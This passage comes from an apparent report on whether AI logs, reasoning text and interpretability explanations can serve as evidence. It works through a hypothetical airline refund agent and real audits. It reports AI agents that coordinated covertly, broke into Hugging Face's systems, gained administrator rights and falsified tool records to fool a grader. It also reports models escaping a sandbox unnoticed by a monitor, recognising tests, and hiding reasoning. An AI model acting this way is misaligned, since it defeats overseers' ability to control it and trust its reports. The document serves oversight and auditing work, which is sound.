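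METR was able to publish some of the evidence, including that Anthropic's index of benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That supports the headline figure fairly well. The public has less evidence about whether progress will keep accelerating. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about them several times as new details arrived, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes an even stronger case than the published part. Perhaps it does, but METR's remark about several plausible interpretations suggests that another competent reader might see the same evidence differently.

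Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, explained the company's redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot, which made METR's work harder to check. But he said an exact account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had got this trade-off right, although it was still weighing the pros and cons. He said the company planned to publish its own analysis of the pace of progress within weeks.

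The worry about a roadmap is serious, because if AI research really is accelerating dangerously, publishing details of how to do it is unlikely to make anyone safer. The commercial reason deserves more suspicion, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had an interest in what investors read. Both are reasons not to publish the evidence, but neither rules out showing METR's full report of about 100 pages to another evaluator or a regulator in confidence. METR had been the second reader of Anthropic's August report, but it became the first reader when it produced its own estimate, and the public still needed someone outside both organisations to check that estimate. Zvi, following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full report.

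Every extra reader is another possible source of leaks. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the most restricted level only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are working on. Even so, METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A company could reasonably cite such incidents to limit the number of outside readers, but they are a weak argument for excluding them all.

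### Permission, goodwill and shared blind spots

Anthropic chose to let METR in and could also choose what to withhold. In a small number of cases it withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. On 15 October it agreed to a broader arrangement. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. Its redaction rights are much broader for the November assessment, which began under earlier terms that let it redact anything non-public. But Anthropic granted this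 access voluntarily, and a company with more to hide could decline unless the law made such audits mandatory.

METR depends on AI companies mainly for access to their internal records, which donations can't buy. It is funded by donations, accepts no funding from AI companies and cannot take gifts from employees of the leading developers, though it uses substantial free access to their models. In August it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and rules to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. These would help with divided loyalties, but an evaluator that a company can shut out would still have a reason to be tactful.

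Some evidence suggests that an evaluator can be blunt and keep its access. In May METR publicly found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and in August the company opened its data to METR for the acceleration study. One company's behavior over one summer doesn't prove much, especially since METR has said it softened some of its decisions to protect its relationships. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body to oversee the auditors, which could help by examining claims that an evaluator dropped and redactions it chose not to contest.

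Even a fearless second reader helps little if she makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each of the airline's two readers spots 80% of forbidden refunds. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only about 4% of those refunds. But if they miss the same ones because they both rely on the grader that passed run 17, they will miss 20%, as one reader would alone, and the second reading will only increase confidence in the result.

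METR's work at Anthropic carried some of this risk. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who collected data, did analysis and gave feedback. METR believed these researchers knew more than anyone else about measuring the acceleration, so it would have been foolish not to use them. But an outsider who learns what the data mean from the people who produced them may also pick up those people's assumptions.

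If two readers work separately, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many faults both missed. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 tasks of τ-Bench Airline, and Amazon's team flagged 24, with 20 in common. Kirgis and colleagues thus caught 20 of Amazon's 24, or 83%. If they caught the same share of all the faulty tasks, there were about 30 in total (25 divided by 0.83). The two teams flagged 29 different tasks, so about one faulty task was missed by both. The method comes from ecology, where researchers estimate a population by marking some animals, releasing them and counting how many turn up in the next catch. It assumes that all the flagged tasks really are faulty and that a faulty task found by one team was no more likely to be found by the other. If both teams tended to miss the same kind of fault, the estimate would be too low.

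The airline might therefore do better to choose a second reader with a different background from the first. Someone who has spent years handling refund disputes could notice things in the transcripts that another machine-learning engineer would miss, though she might need help with error 504.

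## Whether the log of a learned system can be trusted, and who can read it

Two readers with different backgrounds may catch each other's mistakes, but neither can do much about a mistake in the log itself. The airline's specialist and the outside assessor both assumed that run 17 happened as the log describes, much as crash investigators rely on a flight recorder.

A flight recorder stores sensor readings, such as the aircraft's altitude, speed and control positions, and recording them doesn't change how the aircraft flies. An AI agent, by contrast, writes much of its own log. The reasons it gives may not be what caused its actions, it may recognise that it is being tested, and it may act differently if someone repeats the test. The closest equivalent in aviation is the cockpit voice recorder, which records pilots who know that investigators may later listen to them.

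### What reasoning text leaves out

There is a good argument for taking reasoning text seriously. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that a model trained to reason in writing can use the text as part of its computation. Training rewards the model for its final answer and puts little direct pressure on the steps before it, so a model that has learned to keep bad intentions out of its answers may still write them in its reasoning.

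In run 17, the agent's remark about closing the case probably had something to do with the refund it then tried to pay. But the customer's plea may also have pushed the agent towards paying the refund without the text showing it.

Anthropic tested for such omissions in April 2025 by giving two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often made up justifications for those answers.

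Those models are old now, and the measure is disputed. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. An expert who told a board that reasoning text is false three times out of four would be claiming much more than this evidence supports.

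A newer problem is that models can do more without writing anything down. In May 2026 AISI published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which used 25 expert interviews to map how auditing, monitoring and incident investigation might get worse. By December AISI had test results, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an AI agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

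In one AISI test, the model had to solve mathematics problems without written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got past about six minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, an outside test on a wider range of tasks, puts the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same team had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

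A specialist therefore can't conclude much from the fact that run 17's reasoning doesn't mention the sick father. Weighing a plea against a refund policy takes far less work than solving a 40-minute mathematics problem, and an agent could do it without writing out any reasoning.

Models have also become better at following instructions about what their reasoning should contain. OpenAI tested this on more than 13,000 tasks. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, for reasoning of about a thousand tokens, GPT-6 Astra complied 60.9% of the time, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no reasoning text. AISI found that models still struggle to control reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of words. It tested only models that it had told to control their reasoning, so its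 results don't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

Reviewers cannot rely on a model's actions alone and ignore its reasoning. AISI told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all of the most complicated escapes, and AISI still considers monitoring useful. Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that monitoring reasoning text "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack.

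### Repeating a test that the model may recognise

The assessor in the airline case wanted to repeat the test without the two-reply limit. That is a better way to find the cause than reading the agent's reasoning more closely, but one rerun would prove little because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random. Two runs from the same starting point can differ from the first sentence.

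Suppose an agent in the same position as in run 17 attempts the refund one time in five. Five reruns would have about a 33% chance of containing no attempts, and the supplier could present them as proof that run 17 was a fluke. The airline would do better to run the same situation 100 times with the limit and 100 times without it. If it counted 20 attempted refunds with the limit and two without, it would have good evidence that the limit affects how often the agent attempts the refund, whatever the agent wrote about its reasons.

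OpenAI does something similar with real conversations. *How we measure alignment* describes removing identifying details from a conversation and having different models continue it from the same point. If an agent makes a tool call that the original agent did not make, a separate language model simulates the tool's reply from a snapshot of the files and the recorded calls. The simulated replies may contain inconsistencies from which the agent can infer that its surroundings are artificial.

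Two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar situations during real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. Depending on the model, references to a test appeared in the reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test attempts and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

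The explanation may be what the models thought was being tested. Agents succeeded 61.3% of the time when they identified the real purpose in their reasoning, which was to test whether they respected warnings. When an agent thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it treated the warning itself as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen could only roughly match test cases with real ones, and six models is a small sample.

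The models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so a board could have used the scores to choose between two models. But it would have been wrong to read the scores as the rate at which either model ignores warnings in real use.

Evaluation awareness is now common enough to affect most results. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced alignment test results. OpenAI found that o3 and later models reasoned about grading and oversight more often as their capability training progressed, so poorly designed tests are not the only cause.

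All these figures count only the suspicions that a model writes down, and a model that can solve hard problems without written steps can presumably recognise a test without them too. A director who hears that an agent attempted no forbidden refunds should also hear how often its reasoning mentioned a test, though even a low number would not show that the agent was unaware of being tested. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

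### When a model's words about itself count as evidence

The airline could also ask the agent why it tried to pay the refund. The agent would give a fluent answer, which a board might find more persuasive than anything in the log.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) sets out two conditions that such an answer must meet, taken from the philosophy of testimony. Its reference condition is that the statement must be about the machine that produces it. Its causation condition is that the statement must depend on the state it reports. A person's statement that it is raining is evidence about the weather because the rain is one of the reasons she made it.

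Šekrst applied these conditions to statements about consciousness. She used two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers have published intermediate versions and training text. She examined 66 versions saved during the first phase of training and three from later stages, along with about 90,000 generated passages. Denials of consciousness were almost absent from the large body of text used in the first phase, but frequent in the small set of example dialogues that developers chose for later training.

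The trained models' answers also changed with the way she asked. Removing the formatting that marks whose turn it is to speak had more effect than any rewording of the question. When she asked one trained model for its own diary, it described a typical human day. She concluded that a model's claim to be conscious, or not to be, is no evidence if the model was trained to make it.

Her models had between 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than the systems that boards and courts will be asking about, and she does not claim that her data prove anything about those larger systems. The two conditions are still useful for run 17. If the airline opens a new session and asks about the refund, the copy of the model that answers normally knows only what the airline shows it of the earlier run. When it says "I" about that run, it is referring to events it can read about, just as the specialist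 can.

If the model then apologises for giving in to the customer, the airline can test whether the apology depends on what happened by showing the model a similar run in which no customer pleaded. If the model apologises for giving in there too, the apology is not evidence about run 17. A denial would need the same test, because training also produces sentences like "I followed the policy at all times".

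Reasoning text from run 17 itself deserves more trust, since the agent produced it during the run and it could affect the next step. A reader can also compare that text with what the agent told other people. AISI made this comparison for Claude Mythos Preview and found that the model was significantly more likely than Claude Opus 4.6 to produce outputs that were misleading when judged against its own reasoning.

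Questioning a model afterwards can still help an investigator. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that asking models follow-up questions and giving their new reasoning to a monitor made misbehaviour easier to detect. Investigators can therefore use the answers as leads without assuming they are true.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised board, and about 700 joined the attack. *Suspicious Minds* (2026), by Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter, opens with this incident and argues that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability.

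OpenAI let three outsiders examine what the agents had done: two from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their findings on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They describe the limits of their evidence in unusual detail.

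OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, the investigators tried to measure how much this search had missed. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the agent for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger scale and estimated that the first set contained roughly 30% of the activity.

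The company then invited the investigators back and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, this time using a simple search for any agent that had used the board. Some were transcripts they already had, so the combined set was about 1,300. The investigators drew another 100 messages, traced 99 to an agent in that set, and found the exact action behind 93. They concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it, because many had pieces missing. With one miss in 100, the 95% lower confidence bound is only about 95%, so "well over 95%" is a best estimate and may be slightly too high.

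They could make this check only because both the board and the transcripts recorded what the agents sent. With the transcripts alone, they could not have measured what was missing.

With more data and time, the investigators learned on their third visit that some agents had falsified records in their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contain tool-call entries that misstate what the agent did or what the tool returned. The agents' reasoning suggests that they falsified entries to fool an automated grader they expected to read the transcripts, but OpenAI had not set one up. The falsified entries found were all small trials and easy to recognise once someone looked, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

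Some of the tool records in these transcripts were false, and the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about falsifying them. The investigators looked for signs that agents had manipulated the reasoning text to fool the grader and found none. It is usually sensible to trust the machine's record of events over the model's account of itself, but here a reader who dismissed the reasoning as unreliable would have lost some of the best evidence that the tool records were false.

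On other points the investigators had to rely on OpenAI's word. The company attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. It also attested that nothing critical to the incident was missing from 26 June to 6 July, a period for which the investigators saw one transcript and no messages. OpenAI had replaced the server on 6 July, which erased an earlier message board. It copied the main board on 20 July. By then, according to the company, agents had gained administrator rights over the servers that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but they had no transcripts from the final days.

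The investigators had to do some reconstruction even to establish the order of events, because the transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. They estimated the missing times from clock readings that agents happened to encounter. When they tested this method on known times, the median error was about 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours.

They also could not run the test again, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal research model behind roughly 95% of the agents after the incident. According to OpenAI, its own researchers couldn't use the model either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it meant nobody could check whether an agent would do the same thing twice, or what it would do under different instructions.

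The public can see even less of the record. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so Wijk and colleagues paraphrased others and marked where they were unsure what an agent had meant.

### AI readers and false alarms

The investigators did not read most of the transcripts themselves. Many ran to several million tokens. If each had only one million, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for one transcript and more than 30 years of full-time work for all 1,300.

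They used AI readers instead, with about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. The readers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that about 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on. The investigation therefore relied on a model made by the company under examination to judge agents that included copies of the same model.

The investigators report that one AI reader left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When one agent submitted malicious code with an innocent description, the reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies by the readers, but they were not confident that they would have noticed any. They thought a competent person with enough time would have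 avoided most of these errors, but that they could not have done the work in the time they had without AI.

Using another company's model to read the log would reduce the conflict of interest, but the company being evaluated may not allow it. According to Exame, for a time OpenAI asked AISI to process full reasoning text only with OpenAI's models. AISI said the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare, and warned that models from one family may share blind spots.

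In one of AISI's simulations, GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations committed by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when given only the actions and 51% when also given the full reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI gives neither the number of cases nor an explanation. The reasoning may have made the violations sound justified. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports on other research that points the same way. But researchers have also found cases where reasoning text exposed problems that the actions alone did not. It would be prudent to have an AI reader check each transcript with and without the reasoning, and to have a person review every transcript where the results differ.

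Evaluators need to know how often an AI reader is wrong before they rely on it. AISI revised one reader several times to reduce its false alarms, then tested it on examples of cheating that people had already identified, to estimate how many it missed. AISI correctly describes the resulting counts as lower bounds, because the examples people find by hand are probably the easier ones. The count of 96 falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face case is also a minimum, because the AI reader missed several that the investigators knew about, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

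A reader with good error rates can still produce mostly false alarms when incidents are rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 transcripts contain a real incident, and an AI reader catches 90% of the incidents and wrongly flags 1% of the clean transcripts:

| | Real incident | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

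In general, if a log has *N* transcripts and *r* of them contain an incident, and the reader catches a share *s* of the incidents and flags a share *f* of the clean transcripts, then the share of flags that are real is

*sr* / (*sr* + *f*(*N* − *r*)).

Here that is 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%. A board told of "1,089 suspected incidents" would think the problem almost eleven times as large as it is.

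An analyst can correct the total by subtracting the expected false alarms if she knows the false-alarm rate exactly. But if she believes the rate is 0.9% when it is really 1%, she will estimate 212 incidents from the same 1,089 flags instead of 100. To measure the rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, she would have to run the AI reader on about 38,000 transcripts that people had already confirmed as clean.

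At ten minutes each, people could read the flagged transcripts in about 180 hours, compared with nearly 17,000 for the full set. A second AI reader with the same error rates could cut the flagged set to 81 real incidents and about ten false alarms, provided its mistakes were independent of the first reader's, but it would also raise the number of missed incidents from ten to 19.

The 50,000 transcripts in the airline's lawsuit have the same problem. A reader that wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones would produce about 500 false alarms, more than the 40 violations the supplier's expert counted or the roughly 400 the airline's expert suspects. Neither expert could use unchecked flags from such a reader to defend her figure in court.

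### What a log needs before it can serve as an original

In a US federal court, an accurate printout of a falsified log entry would still count as an original, so the log needs protection from tampering before anyone prints it.

The log needs to be stored where the system under test can't change it, but that would not have been enough in the Hugging Face case. The investigators found no transcript that an agent had successfully edited later. The false entries were already false when they were logged. The evaluator therefore also needs to record tool calls and their results at a point the agent can't reach, and to keep a second record from another source to compare with the log, as the message board was compared with the transcripts.

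The log should identify the exact version of the model and the settings of the run, including the instructions, the tools, the limits and any safeguards the evaluator switched off. For example, AISI's sandbox figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 come from a pre-release version without its safeguards, so a regulator would be wrong to apply them to the public product. The evaluator should also record the time of each action, which would have saved the investigators much guesswork. If possible, the developer should store the model itself securely so that an outsider can repeat the run.

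The log should also record what the grader examined. OpenAI's grader on ExploitGym checked the agents' final answers without reading the transcripts, so an agent could have got a perfect score by cheating. Anyone given only the score would also need to know what the grader had not examined.

Finally, the log should come with a list of its known gaps. In the Hugging Face case, system resets erased an estimated 3 to 4% of the activity of the agents on the board, and some transcripts stopped early. The rest of the log can still be useful, but an expert who says she found no other incidents should also say how much of the activity she could not see.

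The airline can meet most of these requirements with little effort. For run 17, it can ask the payment provider for its own record of the failed request. If that record shows an attempted payment of $312 at the same moment, the director no longer has to rely on the agent's log for the most important fact in the case.

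## Whether interpretability outputs have a raw form at all

The payment provider's record can show that the agent in run 17 tried to pay a refund, but not why, and the agent's reasoning text may leave out the real cause. The airline might therefore ask an interpretability specialist to examine the model's internals. Suppose she returns with a diagram with an arrow from a box labelled "emotional appeal" to a box labelled "pay refund", and one sentence for the board: "The customer's plea caused the attempted refund."

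If a director asked for the raw record behind that sentence, the specialist would probably show her the diagram, which is already an expert's interpretation. Two doctors who disagree about an X-ray can look at the same film, but two interpretability specialists share only a long list of numbers that neither can read. Each has to turn those numbers into something readable before they have anything to disagree about.

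### From activations to a sentence

A language model processes text in tokens, and at each token every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. GPT-2 small, a tiny model from 2019 that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each list, or more than 9,000 numbers for a single token.

The specialist can't look up which number stands for a pleading customer. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain that a single unit of a network often responds to several unrelated things, and that a network may represent more concepts than it has units. She therefore has to break the activations into parts, label the parts and work out how they affect one another. For run 17, her choices might look like this:

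| Stage | What the specialist has | What she chose |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Lists of numbers from run 17 | One layer, and the tokens just before the refund call |
| Decomposition | 40 active features out of 65,000 | The type of dictionary, its size and the text it learned from |
| Label | "Emotional appeal" for one feature | Who or what wrote the label, and from which examples |
| Diagram | An arrow from that feature to the refund | The measure of influence, and the cut-off for leaving arrows out |
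| Sentence | "The customer's plea caused the attempted refund." | The word "caused" |

Specialists often do the decomposition with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of patterns, called features, using only a few at a time. The reconstruction always loses some information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with a reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

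A dictionary's features also depend on the text it learns from. A dictionary trained on the general text used to build language models usually lacks a good feature for refusing a harmful request, while one trained on chat conversations has one. If the specialist used the first kind on run 17, she might find no sign of the model refusing a refund even if the model represents that refusal.

Chance also affects the result, because training starts from random numbers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only that random start. Dictionaries of about 131,000 features for the same part of a Llama model then shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of the features the model truly uses.

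*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result: features that reappear from one training run to the next carry most of the useful signal, while the others mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. The airline's specialist could therefore retrain her dictionary a few times and check whether "emotional appeal" comes back.

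To label a feature, a person or another AI model reads the passages where the feature is most active and looks for what they have in common. If those passages are letters from people who want an exception because a relative is ill, "emotional appeal", "illness in the family" and "request for an exception" would all fit, and each would suggest a different remedy to the airline. Sharkey and colleagues regard such descriptions as hypotheses until someone has tested them.

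The arrows come from a further calculation, which estimates how strongly one feature affects another or the model's output. Specialists leave out the weak arrows to keep the diagram readable. If the arrow from the reply limit fell just below the cut-off, the board would not see it.

### Tools that write their own explanations

A newer tool skips the dictionary and produces English. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under examination. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained such pairs at Anthropic to make the rebuilt activation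 as close as possible to the original. They score a pair as

1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (mean squared error of always guessing the average activation).

A score of 0 means the reconstructor did no better than guessing the average, and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. The tools scored 0.6 to 0.8.

A high score shows that the description carries information about the activation, but the formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and describe what a language model must be thinking about at the end of each one. They then trained the verbaliser to imitate those descriptions. They write in an appendix that their prompt to Opus 4.5 "deliberately leads the witness" and inevitably introduces unknown biases. A lawyer would want to know about this prompt before a jury heard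 the verbaliser's account of run 17.

The specialist still has to choose a layer and a token. In one experiment on a model with a planted flaw, verbalisers trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint named the cause of the flaw, but those trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. In another, the researchers read descriptions at 50 random tokens of each long response to a blackmail scenario. They found signs that the model suspected a test in fewer responses this way than by reading the responses themselves.

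Describing every token would avoid that problem, but it takes too much compute for long transcripts. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.7 million descriptions and found that on three of four datasets, describing a well-chosen 5% of positions revealed a threat almost as often as describing all of them, though the benefit depended on the task.

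The descriptions also contain false statements at a substantial rate, which further training did not reduce in Anthropic's tests. One description of a passage about Korean royal history named a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for broad themes, especially those that recur at several tokens, and distrusting details. But they could measure accuracy only for claims that anyone can check against the text, because there is no comparable way to check claims about what the model was thinking.

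Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether a reader could at least reject a false description. The reconstructor served as a very favourable stand-in for a human reader, because it could compare each candidate with the true activation. It chose the tool's own description over descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent version with one false claim, it chose correctly only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The experiment covers one released tool and only 35 of these harder comparisons. If the result holds more widely, a description could be recognisably about run 17 and still be wrong about what the airline wants to know.

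*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that users nevertheless tend to rely on the reconstruction score as their main test of whether an explanation is faithful. That is risky. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that with continued training, the score kept rising while their tools got worse at revealing how a model had solved mathematics problems without written working. They reduced false claims in the tools' descriptions by having another model reward true statements and penalise false ones. But doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges, so they used this method only in a short final phase.

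### Mahale's 15,840 analyses of one small model

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much the final sentence depends on the analyst's choices. The test case was GPT-2 small completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Researchers explain this ability by searching for a circuit, a subset of the model's 32,491 internal connections that accounts for the behaviour.

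An analyst has to make seven choices in this search: the search method, how to switch off parts of the model, the altered text to compare with, the measure of success, the threshold for keeping a circuit, the wording of the prompts and the random sample of prompts. Mahale took every option from a published implementation and registered the plan before running it. A fixed program then turned each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU's documentation rules, giving where in the model the circuit mainly lies and how spread out it is.

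One of the seven search methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations of choices. Of these, 7,561 yielded a claim, and the rest produced no circuit that met the threshold. The most common claim (41.1% of the total) was that the behaviour was in the model's early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) was that it was in the late layers.

Mahale summarises the disagreement as a flip rate, the probability that two different analyses picked at random make different claims. If there are *N* analyses and *n_c* of them make claim *c*, the flip rate is

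*F* = 1 − Σ *n_c*(*n_c* − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1)),

where the sum runs over all the claims. For the 7,561 analyses it was 73.2%.

Mahale also proposes a rule for deciding whether a claim is stable enough to file with a regulator. Let π* be the share of analyses that make the commonest claim, and let α be the share of dissent that the regulator will tolerate. The claim passes only if

π* ≥ 1 − α.

A regulator that tolerated 20% dissent would require a share of at least 80%, nearly twice what the commonest claim achieved.

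Suppose ten specialists examine run 17, and five blame the customer's plea, three blame the reply limit and two blame the way the refund tool works. Of the 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of specialists, 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28 agree, so the flip rate is 1 − 28/90, or 0.69. The most common explanation has a share of 0.5 and would fail the rule at a tolerance of 20%. A board that hired one of the ten would have an even chance of being told that the plea was to blame, and no way of knowing that half the specialists blamed something else.

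If eight of the ten specialists agreed, the claim would pass at that tolerance, even though two specialists picked at random would disagree more than a third of the time. A claim that passes could also still be false, because ten specialists who all used the same bad setting would agree with one another.

The 73.2% figure overstates the problem in some respects. Mahale weighted every combination equally, though an experienced analyst would presumably rule some out, and more than half of the analyses that yielded a claim used the same measure of success. Some of the disagreement was only about how many parts of the model the circuit involved. When Mahale removed size from the claim and compared only circuits with the same number of connections, the flip rate fell to 27.1%.

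The search does detect some real structure in the model. When the claim still included size and the circuits had the same number of connections, the flip rate was 27.5% for the circuits the search found and 42.3% for random ones. Random circuits of 500 to 2,000 connections looked more stable than the ones the search found, but only because a random selection that large includes connections in nearly every part of the model and so almost always produces the same claim. The study covers only one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on a second small model, but nobody knows whether the result holds for systems like the airline's.

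But a flip rate of 27% would still worry anyone who had to act on the claim. Standardising the most influential choice, the measure of success, reduced the original rate only from 73.2% to 59.4%, so a regulator couldn't solve the problem by prescribing one setting.

The analysts described different mechanisms, not the same one in different words. A typical pair of circuits shared about 4% of their connections, and their agreement on which examples they got right was barely above chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

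### Synonyms and conflicting papers

An explanation can change even if the analyst changes none of her settings. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about cultivating a pathogen. After a minor paraphrase, the most active features described workplace culture instead. A safety auditor who relied on those features would have blocked the original and allowed the paraphrase.

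One study compared the 20 most active features before and after a change of wording in five families of models. The results varied a lot. In the worst layer of GPT-2 with one type of dictionary, roughly eight or nine of the 20 features remained after a single word was changed to a synonym, and about two remained after the whole sentence was rephrased. With another type of dictionary for the same model, about 16 remained after the single-word change. The dictionaries may not explain all of this instability, because GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next token after 21% of the single-word changes, so an accurate reading of its activations should sometimes change too.

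Tests like these can find a bad paraphrase but can't show that no worse one exists. Ladner and Althoff therefore used formal verification, which proves a limit that holds for every input in a defined range. For GPT-2, they proved how far a dictionary's output could stray from the model's own calculations when synonyms replaced words in the input. The method can't yet handle a whole model, so they worked one layer at a time, and the gap grew in later layers. Retraining a dictionary with the proof in mind reduced the proven limit by about 90%. Even so, they could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features.

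Peer review doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two published papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later showed that both were partly correct, and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. A court that heard from only one team would have had no obvious reason to doubt its explanation.

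### Faults that interpretability helped find

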